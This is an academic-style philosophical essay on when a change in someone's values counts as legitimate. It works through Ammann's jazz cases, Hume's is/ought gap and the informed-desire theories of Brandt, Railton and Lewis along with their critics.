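# Endorsed Value Change: Is the Rational-Reflection Standard Empirical or Normative, and How Can It Be Assessed?

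## What it means to endorse a change in one's values

Philosophers use the term "value change" for when people come to care about things they were once indifferent to, or stop caring about things that once mattered a great deal to them. Some of these changes look like growing up, others like manipulation or slow drift. A common standard for telling them apart is reflective endorsement, which counts a change as acceptable if the person would approve of it after careful reflection, with good information and without pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether applying this standard is a matter of finding out a fact about the person, the kind that psychology or history could supply, or depends on a judgement about how people ought to reflect.

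Nora Ammann, who writes on the philosophy of AI, devised three cases in 2023 that illustrate the difficulty. Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music, and is so bored that he sleeps through parts of it. But he suspects there is something in jazz he has not yet grasped, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but in a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs on its members. Finley starts with no opinion of jazz. A recommender system, the software that chooses what a video site shows next, keeps showing Finley clips about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, reads books about jazz and goes to concerts.

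All three end up with the same taste. Most people will think that something went wrong with Elsa and not with Daniel, and they needn't decide whether jazz is worth loving to think so. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann concludes more generally that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. Her criterion concerns how far the person steered the change and could have corrected its course. Finley's case is harder to judge. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but a company's commercial interest helped to shape what appeared on the screen, and systems that select content this way can exploit compulsive habits.

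Elsa's case also shows that "endorsing a change" is ambiguous. Suppose she leaves the cult, recovers, and still loves jazz years later. She may approve of loving jazz but deplore how she came to love it. She would then consistently endorse the value while refusing to endorse the change.

### What counts as a change of values

Value change here means a change in what a person or a society cares about for its own sake. People often revise their other wants without changing what they value in this way. David Hume describes these ordinary revisions in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought reason could influence conduct in only two ways, by informing us that something we would want exists or by showing us how to get it. In his example, a man sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and picks a bad way of reaching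 it. Once he learns of both errors, he will stop pursuing the fruit, but his taste in fruit will be the same as before.

New information can change values directly, so a change prompted by news is not necessarily just a change of belief. Suppose a sociable man learns that someone he loved has died, and afterwards he no longer wants company. The news changed what he wanted, rather than showing him that parties were a poor means to something else he wanted. The question is whether the new information gave the person a reason to change, given what they already cared about, or merely caused the change.

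Some economists have doubted that any change in values remains once changes in belief and in means are set aside. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone. On their view, someone who gives up wide-shouldered jackets when the fashion passes wanted social distinction all along, and the jackets have stopped providing it. One could likewise say that Daniel always wanted pleasure and has discovered a new source of it. But a sufficiently abstract want, such as pleasure or "utility", can explain any change after the fact, and it doesn't help predict whether Daniel will take to jazz, chess or neither. The economists' caution is still useful as a first check, since many apparent changes in values turn out to be changes in means.

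A subtler rival explanation is that the value was there from the start and only unfolded. The test is whether the person could have developed differently. A child who cannot bear violence may grow into a pacifist, or she may come to firmly support a strong police force because she thinks that only a state with a monopoly on force keeps the peace. Her adult value is a change if both outcomes were possible, since her early aversion did not then contain it, and is better described as an unfolding if only one was. It is often impossible to know which was the case, so the boundary between change and unfolding stays blurred.

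Within these limits, values can change in several ways. A new value may replace an old one or be added to existing ones, or an existing value may become finer-grained. For example, someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies may come to think that it also forbids misleading people with truths. For whole societies, *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) returns to a scheme that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed more than five decades earlier, in which societies acquire values, abandon them, and redistribute them among their members. A blog post from Cardiff University gives the everyday example of people who were fairly indifferent to having a child and become devoted to it once it arrives. It also cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

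### Three judges

A change in a person's values is hard to assess because it also changes the standards that person would use to assess it. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He now approved of having the preferences he had foreseen and had not wanted to acquire. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he decided rightly with further questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

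*Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) uses grocery shopping to explain Ullmann-Margalit's account of why ordinary ways of deciding fail with big decisions. Someone writing a grocery list has fairly stable preferences and some idea of prices, and can weigh one item against another. Ullmann-Margalit calls these preferences and beliefs the person's rationality base, which they draw on in every decision. A big decision threatens to change that base irreversibly, yet the person has to use their current base to make it. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard disagree about how far anyone can make such decisions rationally.

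One candidate for judging a change in values is the earlier self, the only one who exists when the decision has to be made. But the earlier self can neglect the later self's interests. Another Oxford University Press essay describes an offer of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns eighty. A buyer who loves theme parks now, and who counts only present values, will pay a high price for something the eighty-year-old will probably not much want. The earlier self can also resist changes for the better. For example, a man who despises his neighbours for their religion may well disapprove of the prospect that he will stop despising them.

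The later self's judgment is no safer a guide. While still in the cult, Elsa will say she is glad it opened her ears. We learn little from her approval, because the process that gave her the taste also gave her the approval. This is self-ratification, in which a process of change produces a person who approves of that process. Contented parents, emigrants and converts also judge by values they acquired through the change, and a theory that rejected their testimony for that reason alone would have to reject much that seems sound.

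Asking both selves does not always help either. Policymakers sometimes say that a law or a nudge is justified if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this criterion yields no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice whichever way they went. The man who became a father judges his life a good one, but he would have done the same had he stayed childless.

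One response is to appeal to an idealised self, the person as they would be if they reflected with complete information, no errors of reasoning, ample time and no pressure from others. This judge is meant to correct both the earlier self's ignorance and the later self's bias toward its new values. But the idealisation has to start from some actual version of the person. If the Daniel who slept through the concert and the Daniel who loves jazz were both given full information, they might come to agree, or they might still differ about jazz. If they agree, their reflection converges, and the starting point matters little. If the outcome varies with the order in which they met the facts, arguments and experiences, their reflection is path-dependent, and somebody has to decide which order counts. In either case, somebody also has to choose the conditions for reflection.

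### From "is" to "ought"

Whether that choice is itself a matter of fact depends on the distinction between empirical and normative claims. Observation or experiment could in principle confirm or refute an empirical claim, such as the claim that most people who leave a cult come to regret having joined. A normative claim is about what someone ought to do, want or believe, or what counts as a good reason. An example is the claim that nobody ought to drug another person to make them like jazz.

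In a famous paragraph of the *Treatise*, Hume complained that moral writers move without notice from claims about what is the case to claims "connected with an ought, or an ought not". The complaint applies to reflective endorsement. "Daniel would approve of his change after careful, informed reflection" does not logically entail that his change is acceptable. The argument also needs the premise that changes people would approve of in this way are acceptable, and no survey of Daniel's opinions can establish that premise.

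Logicians have disputed whether there is a gap between "is" and "ought". In 1960, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior produced counterexamples. From the premise that tea-drinking is common in England, it validly follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that conclusion counts as normative, an "ought" has been derived from an "is". If it does not, combining it with the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England yields the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so an "ought" still follows from premises that are not normative.

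In *Barriers to entailment*, Gillian Russell (2023) revises Hume's claim so that such inferences are no longer counterexamples. In the standard logic of obligation, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. A set of premises is descriptive if its truth does not depend on which worlds count as ideal. Russell proves that descriptive premises never entail a conclusion whose truth does depend on this, unless the premises guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's first inference falls under this exception, because the premise about tea is enough to make the conclusion true. In his second inference, the premises taken together are not descriptive.

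This result does not support the idea that claims about value are neither true nor false, as Pigden (2025) points out in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*. A barrier of the same sort stops claims about all swans from following from claims about particular swans, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about all swans. Pigden adds that even if the nonmoral facts somehow necessitate the moral ones, the link between them is not a truth of logic. Hume's gap is therefore compatible with the view that what is good for Daniel simply *is* what he would approve of under suitable conditions, but a philosopher who holds this view must argue for it.

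A favourable verdict of reflection may constitute value, making something valuable, or it may track value, detecting what was already valuable. Hume, who himself traced moral distinctions to feeling, used this contrast against opponents who traced them to reason. Some of them might say that incest is wrong in humans and innocent in animals because only humans have the reason to see that it is wrong. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume replied that reason can perceive a wrong only if the wrong already exists, so the wrong is the object of reason's decisions rather than their effect. If reflection tracks value, Daniel could reflect impeccably and still be mistaken about jazz, and good conditions for reflection are those that make mistakes less likely. If reflection constitutes value, he cannot be mistaken in this way once the conditions hold, so the case for choosing these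 conditions over others has to rest on something other than their accuracy.

### Four questions inside one

To say that a change of values "was rational" or "was one the person would endorse" is therefore to answer several questions at once:

1. What changed, and by what process?
2. Would the person approve of it under conditions C?
3. Why those conditions?
4. What authority does the verdict have?

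Finley's case shows how they differ. An investigator could use viewing records and interviews to study what changed and how. She might find that Finley had only discovered an existing pleasure, or that Finley had come to care about something new. Suppose conditions C are a month away from the site and a plain explanation of how the recommender works. The investigator could also try to find out whether Finley would still approve after that by putting those conditions in place.

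Both inquiries look empirical, but neither is purely a matter of observation. Words such as "coercion" and "manipulation" condemn a process as well as describe it. Where C includes complete information or perfect reasoning, nobody can run the trial, so the answer has to be inferred from what people do under lesser conditions. But the main dispute is over questions that more data about Finley can't settle. One is how to choose the conditions, including why the period should be a month rather than a year, and why Finley should hear about the company's incentives but not about every other kind of music that might have taken jazz's place. Another is why Finley's approval would matter. It might make the change good, be evidence that the change was good, or only give other people a reason to leave Finley alone.

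Philosophers have given four main answers. The first is that the test is entirely empirical, because what people would approve of when well informed is a psychological fact, and that fact settles what is good for them. The second is that the test rests on a normative judgement, since someone must decide which conditions make for good reflection and why its results should count. The third is that the standards come from each person's own standpoint, so what counts as reflecting well depends on values the person already holds. The fourth is that how a change came about decides whether it is acceptable, and later approval cannot justify a process like Elsa's.

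## The view that reflection is an empirical test

On the view that reflection is an empirical test, desires have hidden properties like the solubility of sugar. A sugar lump is soluble because of how its molecules hold together, even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, Finley's love of jazz either would or would not survive a month of informed thought, depending on how Finley's mind works, even if that month never happens. If what is good for Finley depends on facts of this kind, then judging a change in someone's values is like medical diagnosis. It may be very hard, but it requires no separate insight into how people ought to live.

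Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis worked out detailed versions of this view between 1979 and 1989. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already linked a person's good to what they would want if they foresaw the consequences. Murphy (1999) reported a "remarkable consensus" among philosophers who think that well-being consists in getting what one desires. They agreed that the desires that count are the ones people would have if they were better informed.

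### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Hume thought reason can only correct errors about facts and means, which would mean it cannot condemn even a preference for the end of the world over a scratched finger. But people do criticise one another's desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list childish desires, whims and self-destructive desires among the usual targets. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed that to criticise a desire is to show that it would be different if evidence and logic had influenced it as much as they could.

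Brandt applied his test to intrinsic desires, which would persist even if the person set aside all thought of the consequences of getting what they wanted. Sennett writes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt was not clear about why he confined the test to these desires. Sennett guesses that they would resist facts the most, so a procedure that worked on them should work on other desires too. It is unsurprising, for example, when someone stops wanting a medicine after learning that it doesn't work. Brandt derived his procedure from treatments that work partly by confronting patients with information. He called it cognitive psychotherapy because it relies only on reflection on available information.

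Adrian Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism* illustrates Brandt's procedure with a twenty-year-old who badly wants to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far off to worry her. She first gathers the relevant information available to her. The available information is roughly what the science of her day accepts, together with what she could establish from public evidence and logic. Brandt defines relevance causally, so a fact is relevant if having it in mind would change how attractive smoking seems to her. She then represents these facts to herself in what Brandt calls an "ideally vivid way", believing them fully and picturing them in detail. She does this at an appropriate time, such as when she is thinking about cigarettes, and repeats it because a single thought rarely undoes a settled desire.

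Brandt also ruled out influencing her through the prestige of other people, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. So a doctor she admires may not use his standing to persuade her, nobody may call smoking filthy, her parents may not pay her to abstain, and a hypnotist may not calm her down first. Any of these could bring in somebody else's values, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect her desires. Her desire to smoke is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not. Any new desire that the treatment would produce is also rational.

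Brandt relied on the learning theory of his day to predict which desires would fade. As Piper describes it, people acquire many likings in childhood by contiguity, when two things occur together and the appeal of one passes to the other. The liking or dislike then spreads to similar things, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. Thinking repeatedly about a thing as it really is should weaken associations that the facts do not support, and practice in discrimination should help people tell apart things they had treated as alike. A desire should last if its object stays pleasant however closely they attend to it.

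Brandt sorted mistaken desires into four kinds. Some depend on false beliefs. A student may want an academic career because she wrongly thinks her parents would be ashamed of anything less, and then come to want it for its own sake. Other desires are artificial products of a culture, which people pick up from the attitudes around them and could not have got from experiencing the thing itself. A boy may learn a distaste for manual work from his family's sneers, for example. A third kind comes from generalising from untypical examples, as when a girl bitten by one dog comes to dislike all dogs. Lastly, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, so that a man who grew up poor spends his life accumulating money that gives him no pleasure.

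People learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of reflection will shift them, and by Brandt's definition these desires are rational. Brandt accepted this awkward consequence because he wanted to keep "some touch with reality", as Piper quotes him in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, by calling a desire irrational only so far as repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Sennett objects that rational desires would then include those of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers perfectly well and of an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job and still cannot stop. Piper objects that Brandt has told us how to distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

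Brandt could hardly give way on this point, because if he overrode the result of the treatment whenever it looked wrong, he would be judging desires by some other standard. But this creates a serious problem for assessing changes in values, since how firmly a desire is fixed depends partly on how the person acquired it. Brandt's rules would keep drugs and coercion out of the reflection that tests Elsa's love of jazz, but the cult has already used both on her. If it did so thoroughly enough, nothing she later learned about the cult would change her taste, and by Brandt's standard her love of jazz would be as rational as Daniel's. That may be acceptable for a taste in music, but it is much less acceptable if the cult instilled devotion to its leader.

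Sennett also doubts that the clinical evidence supports Brandt. Many of the treatments Brandt drew on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, possibly because relaxed patients take in information more readily. Their success therefore doesn't show that facts alone would have had the same effect. This question is still empirical, since researchers could in principle run the treatments with and without the relaxation and compare the results.

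### Railton's informed adviser

Railton published his account in 1986 in "Moral Realism", an essay he later included in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He agreed with Brandt that people's actual desires are a poor guide to their good, but he did not identify their good with whatever they would want for themselves once informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the problem with that simpler view using a labourer with little schooling, whose fully informed counterpart has studied mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart's desire to work on hard problems is not evidence that the labourer would be better off working on one. Railton therefore made the informed counterpart an adviser to the actual person.

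Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no failures in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. He knows how little clear liquids would appeal to Lonnie and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them. He would want himself to want the clear liquids, so these, and not the milk, are good for Lonnie.

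Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, not because Lonnie-Plus would choose them. These facts include his dehydration, his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the effects of different drinks on his body. Railton calls such a collection of facts a reduction basis and explains the term by comparison with taste. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of the makeup of the sugar and of the person's senses, and these facts would exist even if nobody had tasted any sugar. Likewise, the facts that make something good for Lonnie cause Lonnie-Plus to wish for it.

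These facts can explain what people do and how they fare. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie remains listless, because Tad's wants fit his interests better. Lonnie's beliefs about his interests cannot explain this, since he might be sure that milk would help him and still feel terrible after drinking it.

Interests can also reshape wants over time without any reflection. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and gets worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, a drink he knows from home, and buys some. His mood improves within hours, so he buys more, and by the next morning he is much better. After several more trips and bouts of sickness, he has come to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad and to dislike milk. He may never find out why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism and argues that we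 should expect it to exist because creatures that couldn't learn from experience to want what they needed would not have survived long.

Railton draws some predictions from the theory. Other things equal, people should judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and improve with experience. People with similar characters and circumstances should tend to have similar values. Agreement about what is desirable should be greatest where people are most alike and where trial and error works well. He did not claim to have confirmed these predictions. He also stressed that the mechanism is unreliable, because people can live their whole lives without noticing some of their most basic interests, and cultures can pass on harmful wants just as well as useful ones.

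Lonnie's case is easy, however. He wants to feel better throughout, and he learns that milk is a bad way to do it. This resembles Hume's example of the fruit more than Daniel's coming to love jazz. Railton has harder examples. A student who thought himself cut out for mathematics takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. A worker promoted to management finds himself less inclined to respond to grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. The student may well have discovered something about himself. The new manager's wants now fit his position, but so would the wants of someone the position had corrupted. A mechanism that brings wants into line with a person's role does not distinguish self-discovery from corruption, and the manager's satisfaction with his new outlook would be self-ratification.

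Lonnie's dehydration already explains why he feels ill, so one may also wonder what his "interests" add to the explanation. Railton replies that chemists still explain a great deal by valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, even though physics underlies it. The comparison is only partly fair, because chemists have a worked-out theory of valence, and Railton acknowledged that an equally powerful theory of interests did not yet exist.

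### Lewis on imagining and on desiring to desire

Lewis presented his account at a symposium in 1989, published as Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Michael Smith opened the symposium with a puzzle that helps to explain the appeal of dispositional theories. Someone who judges that an act is right seems to express a belief, but the judgement also seems to bring some motivation to do the act. On Hume's view, beliefs and desires are separate, and no belief can guarantee a desire. A dispositional theory might solve the puzzle by treating the judgement as a belief about one's own desires, namely about what one would be disposed to favour under suitable conditions. Smith was unsure whether Lewis's version linked the judgement to motivation tightly enough to solve it.

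*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009 reprint) holds, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This definition is not very informative until we know what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire. An addict may crave a drug and wish he did not, in which case he desires it without valuing it. Daniel was in the opposite position in the weeks when he struggled to stay awake through jazz records. He wanted to want to hear the music, but he did not yet want to hear it.

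For Lewis, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with whatever they are considering. Someone may be drawn to the idea of a life free of law, custom, loyalty and love with little idea of what it would be like. Lewis thought such blind enthusiasm is almost no evidence of whether that life is a value. The person needs to imagine it thoroughly and then see whether they desire to desire it. The "we" in Lewis's account refers to the speaker and people with similar dispositions. Lewis left open how widely those dispositions are shared. If people turned out to differ deeply, something could be a value for some populations and not for others.

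On Lewis's account, people discover their values through a kind of experiment on themselves. The result is evidence about a disposition, and it can mislead, for instance if the person imagined the thing badly or gave up too soon. Lewis's condition is narrower than Railton's because it requires acquaintance with the thing under consideration, not complete knowledge of everything. It is also better suited to changes in values, because a person wondering whether to become a parent or join a monastery usually lacks a sense of what the life would be like, which more statistics would not supply.

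### Definitions meant as improvements

Few people who call something good mean that a desire for it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, or that an omniscient version of someone would recommend it. A competent speaker can grant that a desire would survive and still wonder whether its object is good. This would refute Brandt's, Railton's and Lewis's accounts if they were meant as dictionary definitions. But each was proposing a better way to use "good", "rational" or "value", much as biologists proposed a better way to classify animals when they stopped counting whales as fish.

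Brandt openly called his definition a reforming one. Sennett sets out two claims behind it. The first is that people can make any identifiable point they make with the word "good" by talking about what is rationally desired instead. The second is that the new vocabulary lets people say some useful things that the old one does not. Sennett is suspicious of the word "identifiable". If a point counts as identifiable only when it can be put in descriptive language, the first claim is true but trivial, and it ignores the possibility that calling something good also recommends it, which no description does. In a later collection of his essays, Brandt (1992) still relies on moral psychology rather than theories about what moral words mean.

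Railton likewise denied that any proof could link the normative to the empirical. He challenged sceptics to come up with an account as plausible and useful as his. Lewis was more candid about the gap. He thought ordinary talk of values might require something that nothing could provide, such as a power to move anyone who understood it. Strictly speaking, there would then be no values. But people often apply a name to whatever comes closest to deserving it, and Lewis thought that what we are disposed to value comes close enough.

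A revised definition turns questions about value into questions about psychology only for people who accept it. Surviving Brandt's test might make a desire rational, or it might only indicate that the desire is rational. Piper calls these the "democratic" and "elite" interpretations. Anyone who thinks reflection is a purely empirical test has to take the democratic interpretation, because the elite one presupposes a standard of rationality that the test does not supply. The philosopher David Enoch has asked why, on the democratic interpretation, anyone should idealise the conditions of reflection at all.

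### Whether anyone could be fully informed

All these accounts presuppose that there is something the person would want under the stated conditions. If nobody could meet the conditions, or if a person could meet them in several ways and end up wanting different things, there is no single fact for psychology to discover.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, finds a problem of this kind in the instruction to represent the facts vividly. The same fact can be presented in many ways, and these can affect people's desires differently. The twenty-year-old might see the risk of lung cancer as a percentage, a curve on a graph or a photograph of a diseased lung. Brandt's ban on evaluative language does not help her choose, since none of these needs to contain a value word. The requirement that the representation be "ideally vivid" does not help either, because even a perfectly clear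 graph can leave her unmoved where the photograph would not. She could go through all of them, but then the order and the time spent on each might matter. Velleman's objection would be harmless if every way of presenting the facts eventually led to the same desires. Whether they would is an empirical question, and for many desires they probably would not.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable because of the difficulty of comparing whole lives. An adviser ranking the lives open to someone must know what each would be like to live. Sobel thought that descriptions would not always be enough, because some experiences contain information available only by having them, so the adviser would have to live the lives. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, sets out the two ways Sobel supposed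 this could happen.

The adviser might live the lives in sequence and remember each one, but the memories would change the later lives. Suppose one option is a quiet life in the village where the person was born. An adviser who has already been a film star and an explorer does not learn what village life is like for someone who has known nothing else, and may well find it dull for reasons that would never have troubled the villager. Alternatively, the adviser might forget the earlier lives before starting each new one, then recover all the memories at the end. Each life would then be fresh, but the adviser would judge the alternatives differently from within different lives, and recovering the memories would not show which judgements to trust. Sobel added that an adviser so far above ordinary people might view an ordinary life with contempt and wish the person dead. Gwern dismisses this suggestion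 because it treats an ideal judge too much like a human being.

Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubted that such an adviser could have any standpoint. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains the argument by contrasting a choice between ice creams with a choice between lives. Someone can taste liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because eating liquorice ice cream does not turn her into a person with different tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a particular sort of person to appreciate them fully. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

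Rosati also argued that even a coherent adviser might have no authority over the person advised. In Norlin's example, someone makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. To grasp that discomfort fully, her adviser must have empathy, which she herself lacks. The adviser may then want her to be more tactful for reasons that don't move her. She may see no more reason to listen than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of what motivates them, and that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial. The point about ideals is good, at least for people who would like to be more tactful. But calling the changes beneficial assumes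 an answer to what is good for the person, which the adviser's verdict was supposed to provide.

Loeb (1995) is closer to Sobel, though according to Gwern his worries are more practical. Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and the verdict might keep changing as more information came in. One could reply that these are difficulties for humans, whereas the theory concerns a mind without human limits, but Loeb thought such a mind would violate the laws of psychology. Gwern rejects this because the laws of physics permit many kinds of mind besides ours. Even if that is so, it does not make the verdict an ordinary psychological fact. We can say what a sugar lump would do in water because it is still sugar when it goes in. But there may be many physically possible ways to expand Lonnie's mind until it held everything, each producing a different adviser, and the actual Lonnie's psychology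 may not favour any one of them.

### Weaker conditions and what they cost

Most defenders of these accounts respond by lowering the standard. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake. No moral theory could meet that requirement, since anyone applying one may face questions they cannot answer. If errors are allowed, an adviser with imperfect memory or incomplete experience can still be useful. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, proposes comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to settle ties and inconsistencies. Campbell says the ranking should be accurate even if it is not perfectly precise. People already do something similar when they rank ice cream flavours.

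This answers only part of the objection. A judgement can be mistaken, or a ranking roughly accurate, only if there is a correct ranking to compare it with. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie is determined by facts about him (the "reduction basis"), not by the adviser's wishes. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests consulting those facts directly, without the adviser. That would work for dehydration, but Railton defines the relevant facts as those the adviser would use in forming a view. Where advisers would disagree, it is therefore unclear which facts belong in the basis and how much each counts. The commenter's better suggestion is to accept some indeterminacy. "Bald" is a usable word even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Similarly, if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for that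 person. Psychology could then still discover that Lonnie should avoid milk, but in many of the choices people find hardest, there would be no better option to discover.

In another thesis that Gwern describes, Anton Tupa challenges the assumption that an adviser must live a life to judge it. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important way, so he thinks that knowing enough truths about a life could suffice. The adviser would then not need the incompatible experiences that trouble Sobel and Rosati. Tupa's view is hard to reconcile with Lewis's account, in which imagining what a thing is like is what makes someone's attitude towards it worth consulting. It also fits Daniel's case badly, because he could have learned every fact about jazz that can be written down without hearing what his friend heard in it.

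A more modest change is to require only the information that a person can absorb. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require people to know everything about their options, not to one that requires them to know only as much as they can. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Murphy also thought that a theory with a more modest condition might escape the objections. Brandt had already partly limited the information required by confining the test to established facts, but Loeb objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. A smoker in 1900 had no studies of lung cancer to consult, so his desire for tobacco might have passed Brandt's test, but tobacco was no better for him then than it would be now.

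Limiting the test to what a person is capable of knowing avoids that problem, since people could always have understood the dangers of smoking. But people's capacities change with training. Daniel could not follow the music at the first concert, and after some weeks he could. If the limit is set by his capacities at that concert, the test excludes the kind of learning that made his change look reasonable. If the limit is whatever he could come to appreciate with enough effort, it includes many skills and tastes that he could not all acquire, and the ones he acquired first might affect how he saw the rest. The conflict between standpoints that Sobel and Rosati described would then recur within one ordinary life, as path dependence.

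Shemmer accepts Sobel and Rosati's objection to Railton's account as it stands, then considers how the account would have to change to be coherent. His first concern is the adviser's motives. If Lonnie-Plus wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for Lonnie, we would suspect him of spite rather than conclude that hard labour was good for Lonnie. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account was meant to explain what being good for someone is. Shemmer instead requires that the adviser's wishes be reasonable and respect the actual person's autonomy. The adviser should recommend a change of desire only if the actual person could in principle have good reason to accept it, given a justification that they, or someone they could trust, could understand.

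Much advice passes this test. If a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, his adviser can point to evidence that anyone could check, and the man already wants to stay alive. But suppose the adviser has tried vanilla ice cream and loved it, while the actual person has only ever had chocolate. Shemmer argues that the adviser's delight gives the actual person no reason to want vanilla. Vanilla is not a means to anything the person already wants, and saying that it would bring more pleasure relies on the kind of notion that the theory was supposed to explain. Even if the person wanted to repeat a particular delight, nobody could check that the adviser had felt the same one. On this version, therefore, what is good for people depends on the desires they have or have good reason to acquire, and on information that is publicly available at least in principle.

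This account is much easier to test and does not require a superhuman mind. But it conflicts with a common intuition, as Shemmer shows with the example of a man who hates homosexuals, more from deep feeling than from any belief that evidence could correct. His informed counterpart has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and now respects homosexuals and wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers will think that the actual man would be better off if he changed in the same way. But no publicly checkable fact, added to what he now wants, would give him reason to do so, and he would probably conclude that the island had driven his counterpart mad. Shemmer leaves open whether to give up the account or the intuition that the man would be better off.

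## The view that the test rests on a normative judgement

Allan Gibbard raises one of the best-known objections to Brandt's theory in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He considers someone who dwells on a vivid and accurate picture of what goes on inside other people's bodies as they eat. Suppose it disgusts him so much that he no longer wants to eat in company, and going over the facts again doesn't help. By Brandt's test, his desire to dine alone is rational, since vivid information produced it, and his old enjoyment of dinners with friends was irrational. Most people would say instead that he has developed a neurosis.

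Brandt cannot dismiss the facts about digestion as irrelevant, because he defines relevance by a fact's effect on desire. His definition also excludes facts that should count. If a heavy drinker reads about liver disease and wants a drink as much as ever, the definition makes the state of his liver irrelevant to his desire. A defender of Brandt could reply that disgust usually fades with exposure, as it does for medical students, so the diner would recover if he persisted. Perhaps he would, but we can judge it reasonable to want to eat with friends without waiting to find out. If one man's disgust never faded, we would not conclude that dinner parties had been a mistake for him all along.

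Murphy quotes Brandt's gloss on his definition, that rational desires "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth". This suggests that the truth supports a rational desire, but a truth can produce a desire without giving anyone a reason for it, just as news of a death can make a sociable man stop wanting company. Similarly, an official may manage to refuse bribes partly by not thinking about what the money would buy. If he pictured the house and the holidays in enough detail, he might start taking bribes, even though he would have learned nothing that counts in favour of doing so.

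### Whether the question stays open

Gibbard's case fits a general argument that G. E. Moore made famous in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thought that whatever natural property someone offers as the meaning of "good", we can agree that a thing has that property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. One property he considered was being what we desire to desire, which Lewis made the core of his theory decades later. For Brandt's definition, the question is "This desire would survive vivid information, but is it rational to have it?" If "rational" meant "would survive vivid information", this would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

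The argument is weaker than it looks. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was, so a property might be what rationality consists in even if nobody can tell this by thinking about the word. But once two people agree about a liquid's chemistry and about how to use the word "water", they have nothing left to dispute. The diner's friends might agree about every fact of his psychology, including that his disgust would survive any amount of reflection, and still disagree about whether he is right to avoid restaurants or should see a therapist. Further study of the diner would not settle their disagreement.

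Gibbard explained such disagreements by saying that to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. On his account, the friends accept different norms about what to want. A philosopher who believes in normative facts would say that one of the friends is wrong about such a fact. The open question is compatible with both explanations, but it suggests that a complete psychological description of someone does not settle what it makes sense for them to want.

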